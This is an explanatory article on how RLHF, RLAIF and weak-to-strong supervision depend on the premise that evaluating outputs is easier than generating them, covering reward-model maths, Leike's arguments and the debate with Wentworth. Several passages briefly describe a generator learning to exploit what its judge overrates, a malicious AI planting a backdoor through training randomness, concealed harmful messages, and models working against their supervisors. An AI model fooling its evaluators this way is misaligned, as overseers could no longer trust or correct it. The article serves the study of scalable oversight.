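# Reinforcement learning from AI feedback and weak-to-strong supervision: the assumption that evaluation is easier than generation

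## How language models are trained from feedback

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) and weak-to-strong supervision are two methods for training language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In RLAIF, a model rather than a person judges another model's answers. In weak-to-strong supervision, a more capable model learns from labels supplied by a less capable one. Researchers study both methods largely because the established way of training language models relies on people to tell good answers from bad ones, which they will not always be able to do.

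Reinforcement learning from AI feedback and weak-to-strong supervision each change one part of the established method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The generator is the model in training, which produces the outputs. The evaluator, or judge, is whoever or whatever scores, ranks or labels those outputs. To show where the judge comes in, this section follows a single prompt through the stages of RLHF. The prompt comes from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) and reads, "Help, I have to give a presentation tomorrow and I'm panicking."

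### Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning

Pretraining needs no judge. Developers feed the network a huge quantity of text, much of it from the web, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position the network gives a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts its parameters so that the token that really came next becomes more probable. For a text of tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$, the quantity to minimise is

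$$-\sum_{i} \log p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}).$$

The training signal is text that somebody has already written. Training on it produces a base model, which treats any prompt as the opening of a document. Given the panicking speaker's sentence, it might continue with the rest of a forum post, or with three more people asking for help. Lambert gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model from Meta, the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It correctly named George W. Bush, but instead of stopping there, as an answer would, it went on to the governor of Florida, a deadline in a gambling law and the weekday on which 2009 began.

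Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the model the form of a reply. People write example replies to prompts, and the model trains on them with the same next-token loss. Developers usually mask out the prompt so that the model learns to produce replies and not questions. The template for this stage and the next is InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors and fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. After this stage, a model will answer the speaker with advice.

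Training on demonstrations, however, requires somebody who can write the good answer. Developers have since used stronger models to do much of the writing, but those models must then be able to write the good answer themselves. Lambert describes Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, as using about a million mostly synthetic examples. Imitation also doesn't show the model which of two passable replies is better, or what to avoid.

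### The reward model

RLHF fills that gap with comparisons. Lambert gives two possible replies to the speaker. One bluntly says to practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking. The other acknowledges that the situation is stressful, then suggests doing one quick run-through and choosing the one or two points that are most important to get across. Both are fluent and on topic, and a labeller picks one.

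The usual reason for asking labellers to choose between replies instead of scoring them, given in the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), is that people's numerical ratings are inconsistent. Two labellers might give the same reply a seven and a five out of ten, but both can say which of two replies they prefer. Their preferences still often differ. The labellers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed 72.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. To get more comparisons from each reading, Ouyang and colleagues had a labeller rank between four and nine replies to the same prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs.

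People cannot keep this up for the whole of training, because the generator produces fresh replies at every step and each of them needs a verdict. So the developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict the verdicts. It is typically a copy of the fine-tuned model with the last layer swapped for one that puts out a single number, $r(x, y)$, for a prompt $x$ and a reply $y$. An old statistical model of paired comparisons, due to Bradley and Terry, turns two such numbers into a probability. If $y_w$ is the reply that the labeller chose and $y_l$ the one that lost, then

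$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ squeezes any difference into the range from 0 to 1. Training makes the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising, averaged over all pairs,

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big).$$

Suppose the labeller preferred the warm reply. If the reward model scores it two points above the blunt one, it gives the labeller's choice a probability of 0.88, and the loss is 0.13. If the scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. If the blunt reply is two points ahead, the loss is 2.13, and the update strongly raises the warm reply's score relative to the blunt one's.

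The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding a constant to every score changes nothing, and a reward of 3 has no meaning by itself. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by convention, shifting the scores so that the human-written demonstrations averaged 0.

In one InstructGPT test, reward models trained on the choices of some groups of labellers predicted those labellers' choices 72.4% of the time and the choices of a held-out group 69.6% of the time. The labellers agreed with one another at roughly the same rate, so this is about as accurate as one could expect, but the models still got more than a quarter of the choices wrong. The largest InstructGPT model had 175 billion parameters, while its reward model had only 6 billion, because the smaller size saved computation and training at the larger size could be unstable. So from the start, the model giving the scores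 could be much smaller than the model being scored, with human comparisons compensating for the difference.

### Reinforcement learning and the penalty

In the last stage, developers use the reward model to train the generator. The generator writes a reply to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (for InstructGPT, proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) changes the generator's parameters to make high-scoring replies more probable. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts and no human labels in this stage. Human judgement affects this stage only through the reward model, although developers can collect new comparisons of the improved generator's replies and repeat the process.

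The score does not act alone. With $\pi$ for the generator in training and $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ for the fine-tuned model it started from, the aim is to maximise the average of

$$r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The average of the logarithm over the generator's own replies is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If training has made the warm reply 100 times as probable as it was at the start, the logarithm is about 4.6, so with $\beta$ at 0.1 the reply loses 0.46 points of reward. A larger $\beta$ keeps the generator closer to its starting point.

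The penalty is there because the reward model is only a proxy. It learned from replies of a certain kind, mostly ones the fine-tuned model wrote, and its scores for very different text may be worth little. Ouyang and colleagues give the purpose as limiting over-optimisation, in which the score goes on rising while the true quality of the replies falls. Lambert derives what the ideal generator under this objective would be:

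$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Because the optimal policy depends exponentially on reward, overrating one reply by a single point multiplies its odds against a correctly scored reply by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 7 when $\beta$ is 0.5 and about 22,000 when it is 0.1. A real training run may not reach this optimum, but it moves toward it, so small errors of judgement by the reward model can have large effects.

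By the measure its makers chose, the recipe worked very well. Labellers preferred the replies of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, a model more than 100 times its size. (The measure was, of course, labellers' preference again. A separate group who had supplied no training data favoured InstructGPT at about the same rate.)

Lambert's book, revised in September 2026, describes newer recipes with many more rounds of training and a large new component, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the final answer to a maths problem or runs tests on a piece of code. Several developers have also recently trained a set of specialist models and then distilled them into one. Where a program can check the output, the question of who should judge it mostly goes away, but it remains for all other tasks. DeepSeek's R1, a model well known for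 its use of verifiable rewards, still finished with a round of training that brought back preference reward models.

### Replacing the judge, and replacing the teacher

RLAIF keeps the same prompts, pairs of replies, loss and penalty, but a language model picks the winner of each pair instead of a person. Lambert credits the name to Anthropic's 2022 work on Constitutional AI, in which the judging model saw a prompt, two replies marked A and B, and a principle from a list that people had written. Its choice was the letter to which it gave the higher probability. Later judges more often write out their reasoning before choosing. Some versions also drop the separate reward model. Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) point out in *Generative Reward Models* that under the Bradley–Terry formula, the difference in reward between two replies is the log-odds that one is preferred to the other, so a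 judge's probabilities can serve as the reward directly. For example, a judge that is 80% sure that one reply beats a reference reply has in effect given it an advantage of $\log(0.8/0.2)$, or about 1.4 points.

People still write the principles, and Burns, Izmailov and colleagues note in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) that Constitutional AI still began with a phase of ordinary RLHF. But the running cost is much lower. Lambert estimates that, as of 2026, a single human preference costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while one from a capable model costs under a cent. His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels have little noise but more bias. The difference matters because noise tends to average out as labels accumulate, whereas a bias shared by all of them does not.

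Weak-to-strong supervision drops the assumption that whoever supplies the labels is reliable. Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, wanted to study people supervising systems more capable than themselves. Such systems didn't exist yet, so they used a small model in place of the person. They fine-tuned the small model on correct labels for a task and had it label new examples, which it did with some mistakes. Then they fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels. Ordinary distillation runs the other way, from a strong teacher to a small student. The larger student could learn the teacher's mistakes along with everything else. The hope is that pretraining has already given it a good grasp of the task, so the labels only have to indicate which task is wanted. If the student outperforms its teacher, the result is called weak-to-strong generalisation. The labels can also record which of two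 chatbot replies is better, in which case the student is itself a reward model and could replace the judge in the pipeline above.

To measure success, Burns and colleagues also train the large model on correct labels, which gives a ceiling. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the distance from teacher to ceiling that the student covers:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{weakly supervised student} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{correctly supervised student} - \text{weak teacher}}.$$

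With a teacher at 60% accuracy, a student at 72% and a ceiling of 80%, the PGR is $12/20$, or 0.6. A student that matches its teacher scores 0, one that reaches the ceiling scores 1, and one that does worse than its teacher scores below 0. When the teacher and ceiling are close, say 78% and 80%, a change of one percentage point in the student's accuracy changes the PGR by 0.5. Computing the PGR requires ground truth, meaning correct answers established independently of the judge under test, so it can only be used in experiments on tasks where the answers are already known.

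### The premise

No step in any of these procedures checks whether a judgement is right. The reward model's loss falls when it reproduces the labels, whether or not they are correct, and the generator's reward rises when it writes what the reward model scores highly. This does little harm in the example of the panicking speaker, since anyone can read two short replies and choose between them. Burns and colleagues worry about a model that produces a million lines of extremely complicated code, when people cannot reliably tell whether the code does what the user asked or is safe to run. A labeller shown two such programs can still pick one, and that choice enters the loss like any other.

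Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) explicitly relies on the premise that evaluating an output is easier than generating it. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Leike, 2024) calls this premise a common theme of scalable oversight, the effort to help people supervise AI systems with the aid of other AI systems. Weak-to-strong supervision is less closely tied to the premise, since Burns and colleagues also associate it with scalable oversight and present their own approach as a way of generalising beyond what a supervisor can judge. The premise matters little while people could have written the answer themselves, or can at least see what is wrong with it. Leike thought that this was still true of hired raters reading chatbot replies in July 2024, but that it would stop being true as models improved. After that point, training depends on judges being able to evaluate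 outputs they could not have produced, and where they can't, it rewards the generator for outputs that merely look good to them.

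## Arguments for and against the premise

Leike had already defended the premise in detail in December 2022, while he was at OpenAI, in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*. He wanted AI systems to do most alignment research and people to check it, which saves labour only if checking the research takes less work than doing it. The plan also depended on recursive reward modelling, in which developers use each trained model to help people judge the outputs of the next, more capable one. If evaluation is easier than generation, Leike reasoned, a person with AI help has an advantage over a generator of similar ability, and developers can move on to harder tasks for as long as that advantage lasts. He didn't expect it to last forever, but it only had to last until models could do a lot of useful alignment research.

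### Leike's evidence

The mathematical argument for the premise comes from the theory of computation. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems for which every "yes" has a short certificate that an algorithm can check that quickly. The standard example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether the variables in a logical formula can each be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. Checking one proposed setting takes about as long as reading the formula. But a formula with 100 variables has $2^{100}$ possible settings, or about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$, and nobody knows a method that quickly finds a satisfying one for every formula that has one. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that P and NP are different, which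 would mean that no such method exists.

Factoring is another problem whose solutions are easier to check than to find. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives the example of multiplying two 1000-digit primes and asking someone to recover them from the product. Checking a proposed answer takes a split second, but finding one is practically impossible, and internet security depends on this difference.

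Leike then gives everyday examples of evaluation being easier than generation. Spectators can usually tell who is winning a match they could never have played in. Shoppers can compare two smartphones without being able to build either. Employers judge their staff in far less time than the staff spend working, and a company that couldn't would promote and fire people more or less at random. He also gives nutritional supplements as a counterexample. Buyers would need laboratory equipment to learn what is in the bottle, and many products don't contain what the label says.

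The premise that evaluation is easier than generation has exceptions, and several of them describe the situation that worries safety researchers. Writing one's own signature is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine. Encrypting a picture of a dog is easy, but determining whether a block of binary data is an encrypted picture of a dog is very hard. Inputs designed to deceive may be much harder to evaluate than ordinary ones. For example, Go programs that play far better than any human still have simple weaknesses that an opponent can exploit. A malicious system could plant a backdoor in a new model by controlling only the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who had never heard of the trick would approve the code.

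The last exception is code that is unsafe to run because it may contain a trojan. Software is easy to check largely because people can run it and see what happens, but this code has to be reviewed first. Leike concedes that rewriting the program from scratch might then be easier than finding the hidden flaw.

He also concedes that none of this proves the premise for alignment research, though he thinks it is strong evidence. He adds that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to do, human researchers would be in trouble too, since anyone who found a solution would be unable to convince the others that it worked. This assumes that when evaluation fails, researchers disbelieve a sound solution. They could instead confidently adopt a persuasive but flawed proposal, and nobody would notice that evaluation had failed.

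### The NeurIPS figures

The essay's main numerical evidence for the premise comes from NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference whose organisers had separate committees judge the same submissions. Leike estimates that writing a paper takes more than 1,000 hours and reviewing it takes 12 (four reviews of three hours each). Yet the committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time, which he considers a remarkable amount of signal for about a hundredth of the effort.

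The figure means little without the agreement that chance would produce, and that depends on the acceptance rate, which he doesn't give. Suppose each committee accepts a quarter of the papers. Two committees deciding at random would both accept a paper with probability $0.25^2$ and both reject it with probability $0.75^2$, so they would agree

$$0.25^2 + 0.75^2 = 62.5\%$$

of the time. (At an acceptance rate of 20% the figure is 68%, and at 30% it is 58%.) The real committees covered 14.5 of the 37.5 percentage points between chance and perfect agreement, or about 39% of the distance.

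Agreement is lower among accepted papers. If the committees disagree on 23% of submissions and each accepts 25%, then each accepts 11.5% of submissions that the other rejects, and both accept the same 13.5%. A paper that one committee accepts therefore has a 54% chance with the other. That is higher than the 25% chance for a random submission, but an author might not share Leike's view that the agreement rate is incredibly high.

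He compares the committees favourably with the people who labelled data for OpenAI, who agreed 70–80% of the time. But those labellers were mostly choosing between two replies, so they would have agreed 50% of the time by chance. The InstructGPT labellers' 72.6% agreement is 45% of the way from chance to perfect agreement, slightly more than the committees' result after the same correction.

Leike's second figure is that committees agreed 94% of the time on accepting papers rated for an oral or spotlight presentation. This is strong evidence that reviewers recognise the best work if it means that 94% of one committee's top papers were also accepted by the other. But it could instead mean that the committees agreed 94% of the time on whether a paper belonged in the top tier. That may not be evidence of anything, because with 3% of papers in that tier, the committees would agree by chance $0.03^2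 + 0.97^2$, or about 94%, of the time.

Agreement between committees also doesn't show that their judgment is correct, because two committees with the same training and tastes can both miss a mistake in a fashionable paper. Leike partly allows for this by limiting his conclusion to the task of writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS.

### The halting program

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, disputes the mathematical analogy. By definition, NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. So believing that P and NP differ means believing that, among problems that are easy to check, checking is easier than solving. Wentworth calls this "rather a less impressive claim".

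One argument against the premise is that evaluation can be harder than generation, as it is for programs that halt, meaning they eventually stop running. Anyone can write a program that halts, such as a single line that prints a word. But Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can correctly report, for every program, whether it halts.

Several commenters replied that this compares two unlike tasks, since the generator has to produce one program of its own choosing while the verifier has to handle every possible program. One of them suggested semiprimes, numbers with exactly two prime factors, as a cleaner example. Generating one requires only multiplying two primes, but verifying that a large number is a semiprime apparently requires factoring it.

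That reverses the result of Cook's example by changing only what the verifier receives. Someone who gets only the product has no practical way to confirm the answer, but can do so at once if also given the two primes. Similarly, a program that comes with a readable proof that it halts is easy to check, even though programs in general are not.

In a comment under the post, Vanessa Kosoy made the point formally. A proof system for a problem specifies what counts as a proof and how to check one. Wentworth had shown that generating can be easier than verifying for a fixed proof system. If one fixes only the problem and allows any valid proof system, verifying can never be harder than generating. Given any algorithm $A$ that finds proofs in the old system, one can define a new system in which the proof is an empty string and checking it means running $A$ to see whether it succeeds. Checking in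 the new system is then no harder than generating in the old one. Kosoy calls this trivial. The substantive belief is that for some problems a proof system exists in which checking is feasible, while finding proofs is infeasible in every system.

Kosoy's construction for the trivial half lets the judge redo the work, but a person judging a more capable model may be unable to do it. That person then needs the generator to supply something they can check.

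In *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato study a version of the premise for software. They distinguish discovering true statements about a program's behaviour from checking a statement that somebody has already proposed, and build a general model that lets them state precisely the common belief that discovery is harder. They also prove a form of Rice's theorem. In the original theorem, no algorithm can decide, for all programs, any non-trivial question about what a program computes. So a proposed statement helps the checker, but any checker that never makes a mistake will still fail to reach an answer for some programs.

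### Borderline cases and adversaries

The first commenter under the post thought complexity theory was beside the point because people get the intuition from everyday experience. Reviewing a paper takes less work than writing it, investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort it took to commit, and a user can tell that software is useful without being able to write it. The commenter took the halting example to be about borderline cases. Suppose someone asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. A twelve-inch pile is easy to make and easy to check. Checking a pile of 6.0000001 inches would require precise instruments and a decision about what exactly counts as "tall", but the person who asked can simply request a taller pile. Likewise, someone who asks for a program that halts can send back any program whose behaviour isn't obvious.

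In training, a judge can reasonably give a low score to anything it can't follow, and the generator will learn to write things the judge can follow. Developers lose some correct but obscure outputs, which is probably acceptable.

The reply in Wentworth's defence was that the difficulty comes from adversaries rather than borderline cases. A verifier has to work for every input it might receive, and an adversary looks for the inputs on which it fails. Those inputs look fine rather than borderline, so the judge doesn't send them back. On this view, the everyday examples hold only because the stakes are low. Reviewers don't need to catch every problem in a paper, and if missing one carried a death sentence, almost nobody would feel competent to review. The commenter answered that under the same rule nobody would be competent to write papers either, and that delegating work to AI requires only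 a meaningful chance of catching fraud.

Whether a meaningful chance of catching a flaw is enough depends on what happens when the judge misses one. An employee who commits fraud many times will probably get caught once, and that may be enough to end it. In reinforcement learning, however, the generator is penalised only for outputs where the judge detects the flaw. If the judge catches a random half of all flaws, flawed outputs still score worse on average than sound ones, so training discourages them. But if it catches every flaw of one kind and none of another, training discourages the first kind and may well encourage the second. This can happen without any intent on the generator's part, because the reward favours whatever the judge overrates.

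The two sides came closest on software security. The commenter agreed that verifying arbitrary software is much harder than writing secure software, because an attacker can hide a flaw in one place while the defender has to watch everywhere. But the premise also applies to verification itself, since finding a vulnerability in a large program is very hard, whereas confirming one that somebody has pointed out is usually easy. So people could have AI systems search for flaws in the work of other AI systems, and judge only the reported flaws. As grounds for optimism, Leike cites early OpenAI results in which a model's critiques helped people find 50% more flaws than they found unaided.

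Another commenter objected that confirming a particular problem exists is easy, but the user wants to know that there are no problems. A user can repeatedly ask an AI system for flaws and fix each one it reports, yet never have good reason to trust the answer "this is fine".

Another comment linked this difference to complexity theory. "This program has a flaw" resembles "this formula is satisfiable" because, if it is true, there is a short certificate, namely the flaw. "This program has no flaw" resembles "no setting of the variables satisfies this formula", and no known kind of short certificate works for all such claims. Problems of this second kind form the class co-NP. Most of the questions one would like to ask about an AI system's safety are also of the second kind, because they are about whether something is absent. The commenter's example was a plan that might contain a concealed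 harmful message.

Wentworth's side argued that people shouldn't expect to have noticed undetectable flaws, so not having seen any is very weak evidence about how common they are. The first commenter thought that one could still learn a lot by looking for flaws that take an hour, ten hours or a hundred hours to notice, by asking people to build them, and by working on problems where the truth eventually becomes known, as when somebody demonstrates a vulnerability by breaking into the system. The commenter had looked at some results from the Underhanded C Contest, whose entrants write innocent-looking programs that secretly misbehave, and reported that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out. These results support the claim about confirming flaws, but they don't show how often an unaided reviewer would have found the flaws.

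Neither side persuaded the other. In a later post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth's best guess is that he and Paul Christiano, one of the originators of RLHF, differ because Christiano believes verifying solutions is generally easy. If so, Wentworth writes, delegation is "fundamentally viable in some deep, general sense". The argument about piles of sand went on for so long because delegating to AI systems more capable than ourselves is a workable plan only if people can check the work, and those who doubt that they can need a different plan.

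### What makes a task easy to check

Part of Wentworth's complaint is that the familiar examples are a biased sample. People outsource the work they can check, write it into contracts and build markets around it, so the tasks that come to mind are the checkable ones. Leike's own explanations somewhat support this. Leike says that a sport has to be easy to follow or watching it wouldn't be interesting, and that companies that evaluate their employees badly should lose out to those that do it well. These are reasons to expect evaluation to work in the sports and companies we see, but we can't infer from them whether it works for tasks that weren't selected in this way.

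*Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025), by the AI researcher Jason Wei, lists sudoku, crosswords and the code behind a site like Instagram among the tasks that are much easier to check than to do. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do, and some tasks are harder to check. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes a moment, while learning whether it benefits people in general would take years.

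Wei points out that preparing in advance can often make evaluation easier. A competition maths problem is trivial to mark with an answer key, and a good set of tests saves a reader from going through each new piece of code line by line. The preparation takes work, but developers do it only once and can then mark any number of attempts. However, somebody has to produce the answer key, and for problems that no person can solve, there may be nobody to do it.

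He goes on to propose a "verifier's law", according to which AI is easier to train on a task the more verifiable the task is. He lists five properties that make a task verifiable:

- people agree on what a good solution is
- checking one takes seconds
- one can check many at once
- the result tracks true quality closely
- the result ranks solutions by degree instead of only passing or failing them

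His evidence is that AI systems have so far solved most of the benchmarks (standard tests) that researchers have proposed, and that nearly all popular benchmarks of the past ten years have the first four properties. But he notes that a benchmark without those properties would be unlikely to become popular, so this evidence has the same selection problem as Leike's list of sports.

The Instagram example also shows that some properties are easier to check than others. A layperson can tell within minutes of using the site whether photographs upload and messages arrive, but not whether it is leaking its users' passwords. Security has no short certificate because it is a claim about everything an attacker might try.

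*The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewards for coding agents, reports that verifying solutions has become harder than generating them. Any automatic check is a proxy for what the user wanted, which users don't specify completely. Training then widens the gap between the check and the user's intention, because the model gets better at passing the check. According to the paper, the central difficulty is making a check that scales, is faithful to the user's intention, and holds up under training, all at once. Wei's asymmetry is supposed to be strongest where solutions can be tested, so this is a significant concession from people who train coding models.

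Alignment research, the task Leike cared about most, varies widely in how easy it is to check. People who work on automating it often separate experimental from conceptual work. Experiments test predictions that can fail, and researchers can usually repeat them quickly, with full access to the model under study. Conceptual work includes arguments about which dangers are real, or about whether the evidence justifies deploying a system whose failure would be too harmful to risk in a test. Evaluators can do little with such arguments except think hard about them, and philosophers have not reliably reached agreement that way. Experiments can still help indirectly, for instance by planting errors in philosophical arguments and measuring whether judges find them with a given form of assistance.

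### Four claims under one name

People arguing for and against the premise often mean different things by "evaluation is easier than generation", which can refer to at least four separate claims.

| Claim | What it says | Where a method needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Cost claim | Checking an answer takes less work than finding one | Wherever people do the checking |
| Same-model claim | A model judges answers better than it produces them | RLAIF, when evaluator and generator come from the same model |
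| Weaker-judge claim | A judge can usefully rank the outputs of a more capable generator | RLHF and RLAIF, once the generator has outgrown the judge |
| Optimisation claim | Judgements stay accurate while the generator trains to score well on them | RLHF and RLAIF throughout |

Most of the arguments so far concern the claim that evaluation takes less work than generation. P versus NP is about the number of computational steps, and Leike's NeurIPS comparison is about hours. This claim matters less for RLAIF, because a model's judgement costs under a cent by Lambert's estimate. If a judge needed as much computation as the generator, training would cost more, but the signal would be just as good.

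The same-model claim compares one system's ability to evaluate with its own ability to generate, so the sudoku and smartphone examples have no bearing on it. The claim matters because researchers have made RLAIF work even when the evaluator and generator were fine-tuned from the same starting point, as Dung and Mai (2025) note in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. This raises the question of how a model can learn anything from its own judgments.

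A small calculation shows how, and also shows that the claim in the table is stronger than the method requires. Suppose a generator answers a question correctly with probability $p$. It writes two independent answers, and when exactly one is correct the judge picks that one with probability $q$. Keeping the judge's choice gives a correct answer with probability $p^2 + 2p(1-p)q$, which differs from $p$ by

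$$p(1-p)(2q-1).$$

This is positive whenever $q$ is above one half. If a generator is right 90% of the time, a judge that picks the right answer in only 55% of the mixed pairs still improves accuracy, by less than one percentage point. A single round of selection therefore requires the judge to do better than chance on the pairs this generator actually produces, but it doesn't require judging to be easier than generating. The factor $p(1-p)$ also limits the gain. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, even a perfect judge has no correct answer to pick.

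The weaker-judge claim fits the same formula, since a judge far less capable than the generator is still useful if its $q$ stays above one half. Spectator sports are weak evidence that it would, because spectators have a scoreboard and the rules of the game supply the ground truth. Evaluating a position well can be difficult without a scoreboard, as Leike says of chess. Dung and Mai knew of no demonstration that RLAIF works when the evaluator is substantially weaker than the generator. InstructGPT's small reward model is not a counterexample, since it had learned from people who could read and compare the replies themselves.

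The optimisation claim is that $q$ stays above one half as training changes the generator. It is the hardest of the four to support with everyday examples, because shoppers and referees seldom face an opponent that has practised against their judgement many thousands of times. If the generator's wrong answers become more convincing than its right ones, $q$ falls below one half and selection lowers accuracy. At $p = 0.6$ and $q = 0.4$, choosing between two answers lowers it from 60% to about 55%. Leike's caveat about adversarial inputs applies to this claim, as does most of what Wentworth's side said about adversaries. A person can accept everything in Leike's list of domains and still doubt that a reward model will remain reliable when a generator is trained against it.

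### Whether weak-to-strong supervision needs the premise

Researchers disagree about whether weak-to-strong supervision belongs in this discussion. Dung and Mai include it. They treat "task evaluation is not substantially easier than task generation" as a condition under which a safety method may fail, and they count RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong supervision among the methods that could fail this way. They argue that if evaluation isn't much easier, the human feedback used in RLHF will stop being accurate before models get far beyond human ability. For weak-to-strong supervision, which they describe as a standard way of learning from feedback with a supervisor weaker than the model, they say only that the same reasons apply. They call the whole analysis exploratory.

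In their survey *AI Alignment* (2023), Ji and colleagues write that another method, recursive reward modelling, can extend to harder domains if evaluating outcomes is easier than producing behaviour.

Ansh, a researcher writing on the Alignment Forum, argues for keeping weak-to-strong supervision separate from the premise because there are two ways to train a model more capable than its supervisor. One is to strengthen the supervisor, for instance by having two copies of the model argue against each other in front of a human judge. This approach depends on verification being easier than generation. The other is to leave the supervisor weak and try to make the student generalise correctly from imperfect labels. This approach depends instead on the hope that pretraining has already taught the student the task, which *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes as the usual assumption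 of the field.

It helps to look at what the teacher does. In the basic experiment by Burns and colleagues, the small model labels new examples of a task. It never sees the student's outputs, so it isn't evaluating them. It is answering the questions itself, somewhat badly. There is no gap between judging and producing for the method to exploit, and neither the cost claim nor the same-model claim is involved. The optimisation claim mostly drops out as well, because the labels are already there before the student trains, and the student can't go looking for outputs that the teacher overrates. (It can still learn the teacher's mistakes.)

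This counts against Dung and Mai's argument as stated, but part of the argument still holds. The teacher's labels must carry some information about the right answer. If the teacher's errors reduce its accuracy to 50% on a yes-or-no task where both answers are equally common, its labels carry no information about what the supervisor wanted, and the student can't use its knowledge of the task to work that out. The method therefore needs a claim related to the weaker-judge claim, namely that the supervisor can give better-than-chance labels on tasks at which the student is more capable, whether or not those labels come from evaluation.

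In weak-to-strong supervision, the teacher will often act as a judge, as when its labels record which of two chatbot replies is better. If judging replies is easier than writing them, the teacher will make fewer mistakes as a judge. If developers then use the student as a reward model and train a generator against it, the optimisation claim applies in full. Dung and Mai's view fits this use of the method much better than it fits the basic experiment.

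Some related methods rely on the premise openly. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) uses it to justify training evaluators on easier problems, where people can supply reliable labels, and then using them to improve a generator on harder ones. Ansh suggests transferring between subjects instead of between levels of difficulty. He thinks designing secure cryptographic protocols may be as hard as alignment research, but that people have learned to evaluate it better because they have worked on it for longer. One could train a model on cryptography under strong supervision and hope that its good work carries over to alignment research. Both proposals use the premise where it is most likely to hold and depend on generalisation elsewhere.

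Ansh recommends treating the two approaches as a single research programme, and describes how to combine them. A model writes two replies and then criticises both. A human rater reads the criticisms, picks a reply and records how confident they are. Developers train a reward model only on the comparisons where the rater was confident. This method relies on the premise, because the criticisms have to make the rater a better judge. The reward model also has to extend what it learned from the clear cases to the ones that left the rater unsure. But Ansh doesn't yet see how anyone could become confident that weak-to-strong techniques would work on models that deliberately work against their supervisors.

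## What the formal results show

Suppose a judge accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, and developers keep only the answers it accepts. If the generator is right 30% of the time, the judge accepts 240 of the 300 right answers and 140 of the 700 wrong ones in a batch of 1,000. About 63% of the accepted answers are right, so filtering more than doubles the accuracy. If the generator is right only 2% of the time, the judge accepts 16 of the 20 right answers and 196 of the 980 wrong ones, and only about 7.5% of the accepted answers are right.

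The judge's error rates are the same in both cases. Its acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by $0.8/0.2 = 4$, which turns odds of 3 to 7 into 12 to 7 (63%), but odds of 1 to 49 into only 4 to 49 (7.5%). To reach 63% on the harder task, the judge's acceptance would have to multiply the odds by 84, so a judge that still accepted 80% of right answers would have to accept fewer than 1% of wrong ones. A second acceptance from the original judge would raise the 7.5% to about 25% if the errors in the two verdicts were independent, but it would add nothing if the judge made the same errors each time.

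The example also favors the judge by keeping its error rates fixed as the task gets harder. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes language-model judges as having non-trivial rates of both false acceptance and false rejection, and warns that their performance can be uneven across a set of answers. If a judge is worse on hard questions, its acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by a smaller factor, and those odds are lower to begin with.

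### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turn this kind of improvement into a general definition. Let $u(x, y)$ be the true quality of a reply $y$ to a prompt $x$, for instance 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $J(f)$ be the average true quality of generator $f$'s replies. A judge $g$ gives each reply its own score $\hat{u}_g(x, y)$, and a function $w$ turns the score into a weight that is never negative. Reweighting the generator by these weights gives

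$$f_w(y \mid x) \propto f(y \mid x)\, w(\hat{u}_g(x, y)),$$

and the generation-verification gap is the resulting change in true quality:

$$\text{gap}(f, g) = J(f_w) - J(f).$$

Filtering gives accepted replies a weight of 1 and rejected ones a weight of 0. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty corresponds to a weight of $e^{\text{score}/\beta}$, which gives the ideal generator that Lambert derives for RLHF. The judge can be the generator or another model. In the opening example, the gap is 33 percentage points on the easier task and 5.5 on the harder one.

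For a single prompt, a little algebra shows what the gap depends on. The reweighted average quality is $E[wu]/E[w]$, where the averages run over the generator's own replies, and subtracting $E[u]$ leaves

$$\frac{E[wu] - E[w]E[u]}{E[w]} = \frac{\text{Cov}(w, u)}{E[w]}.$$

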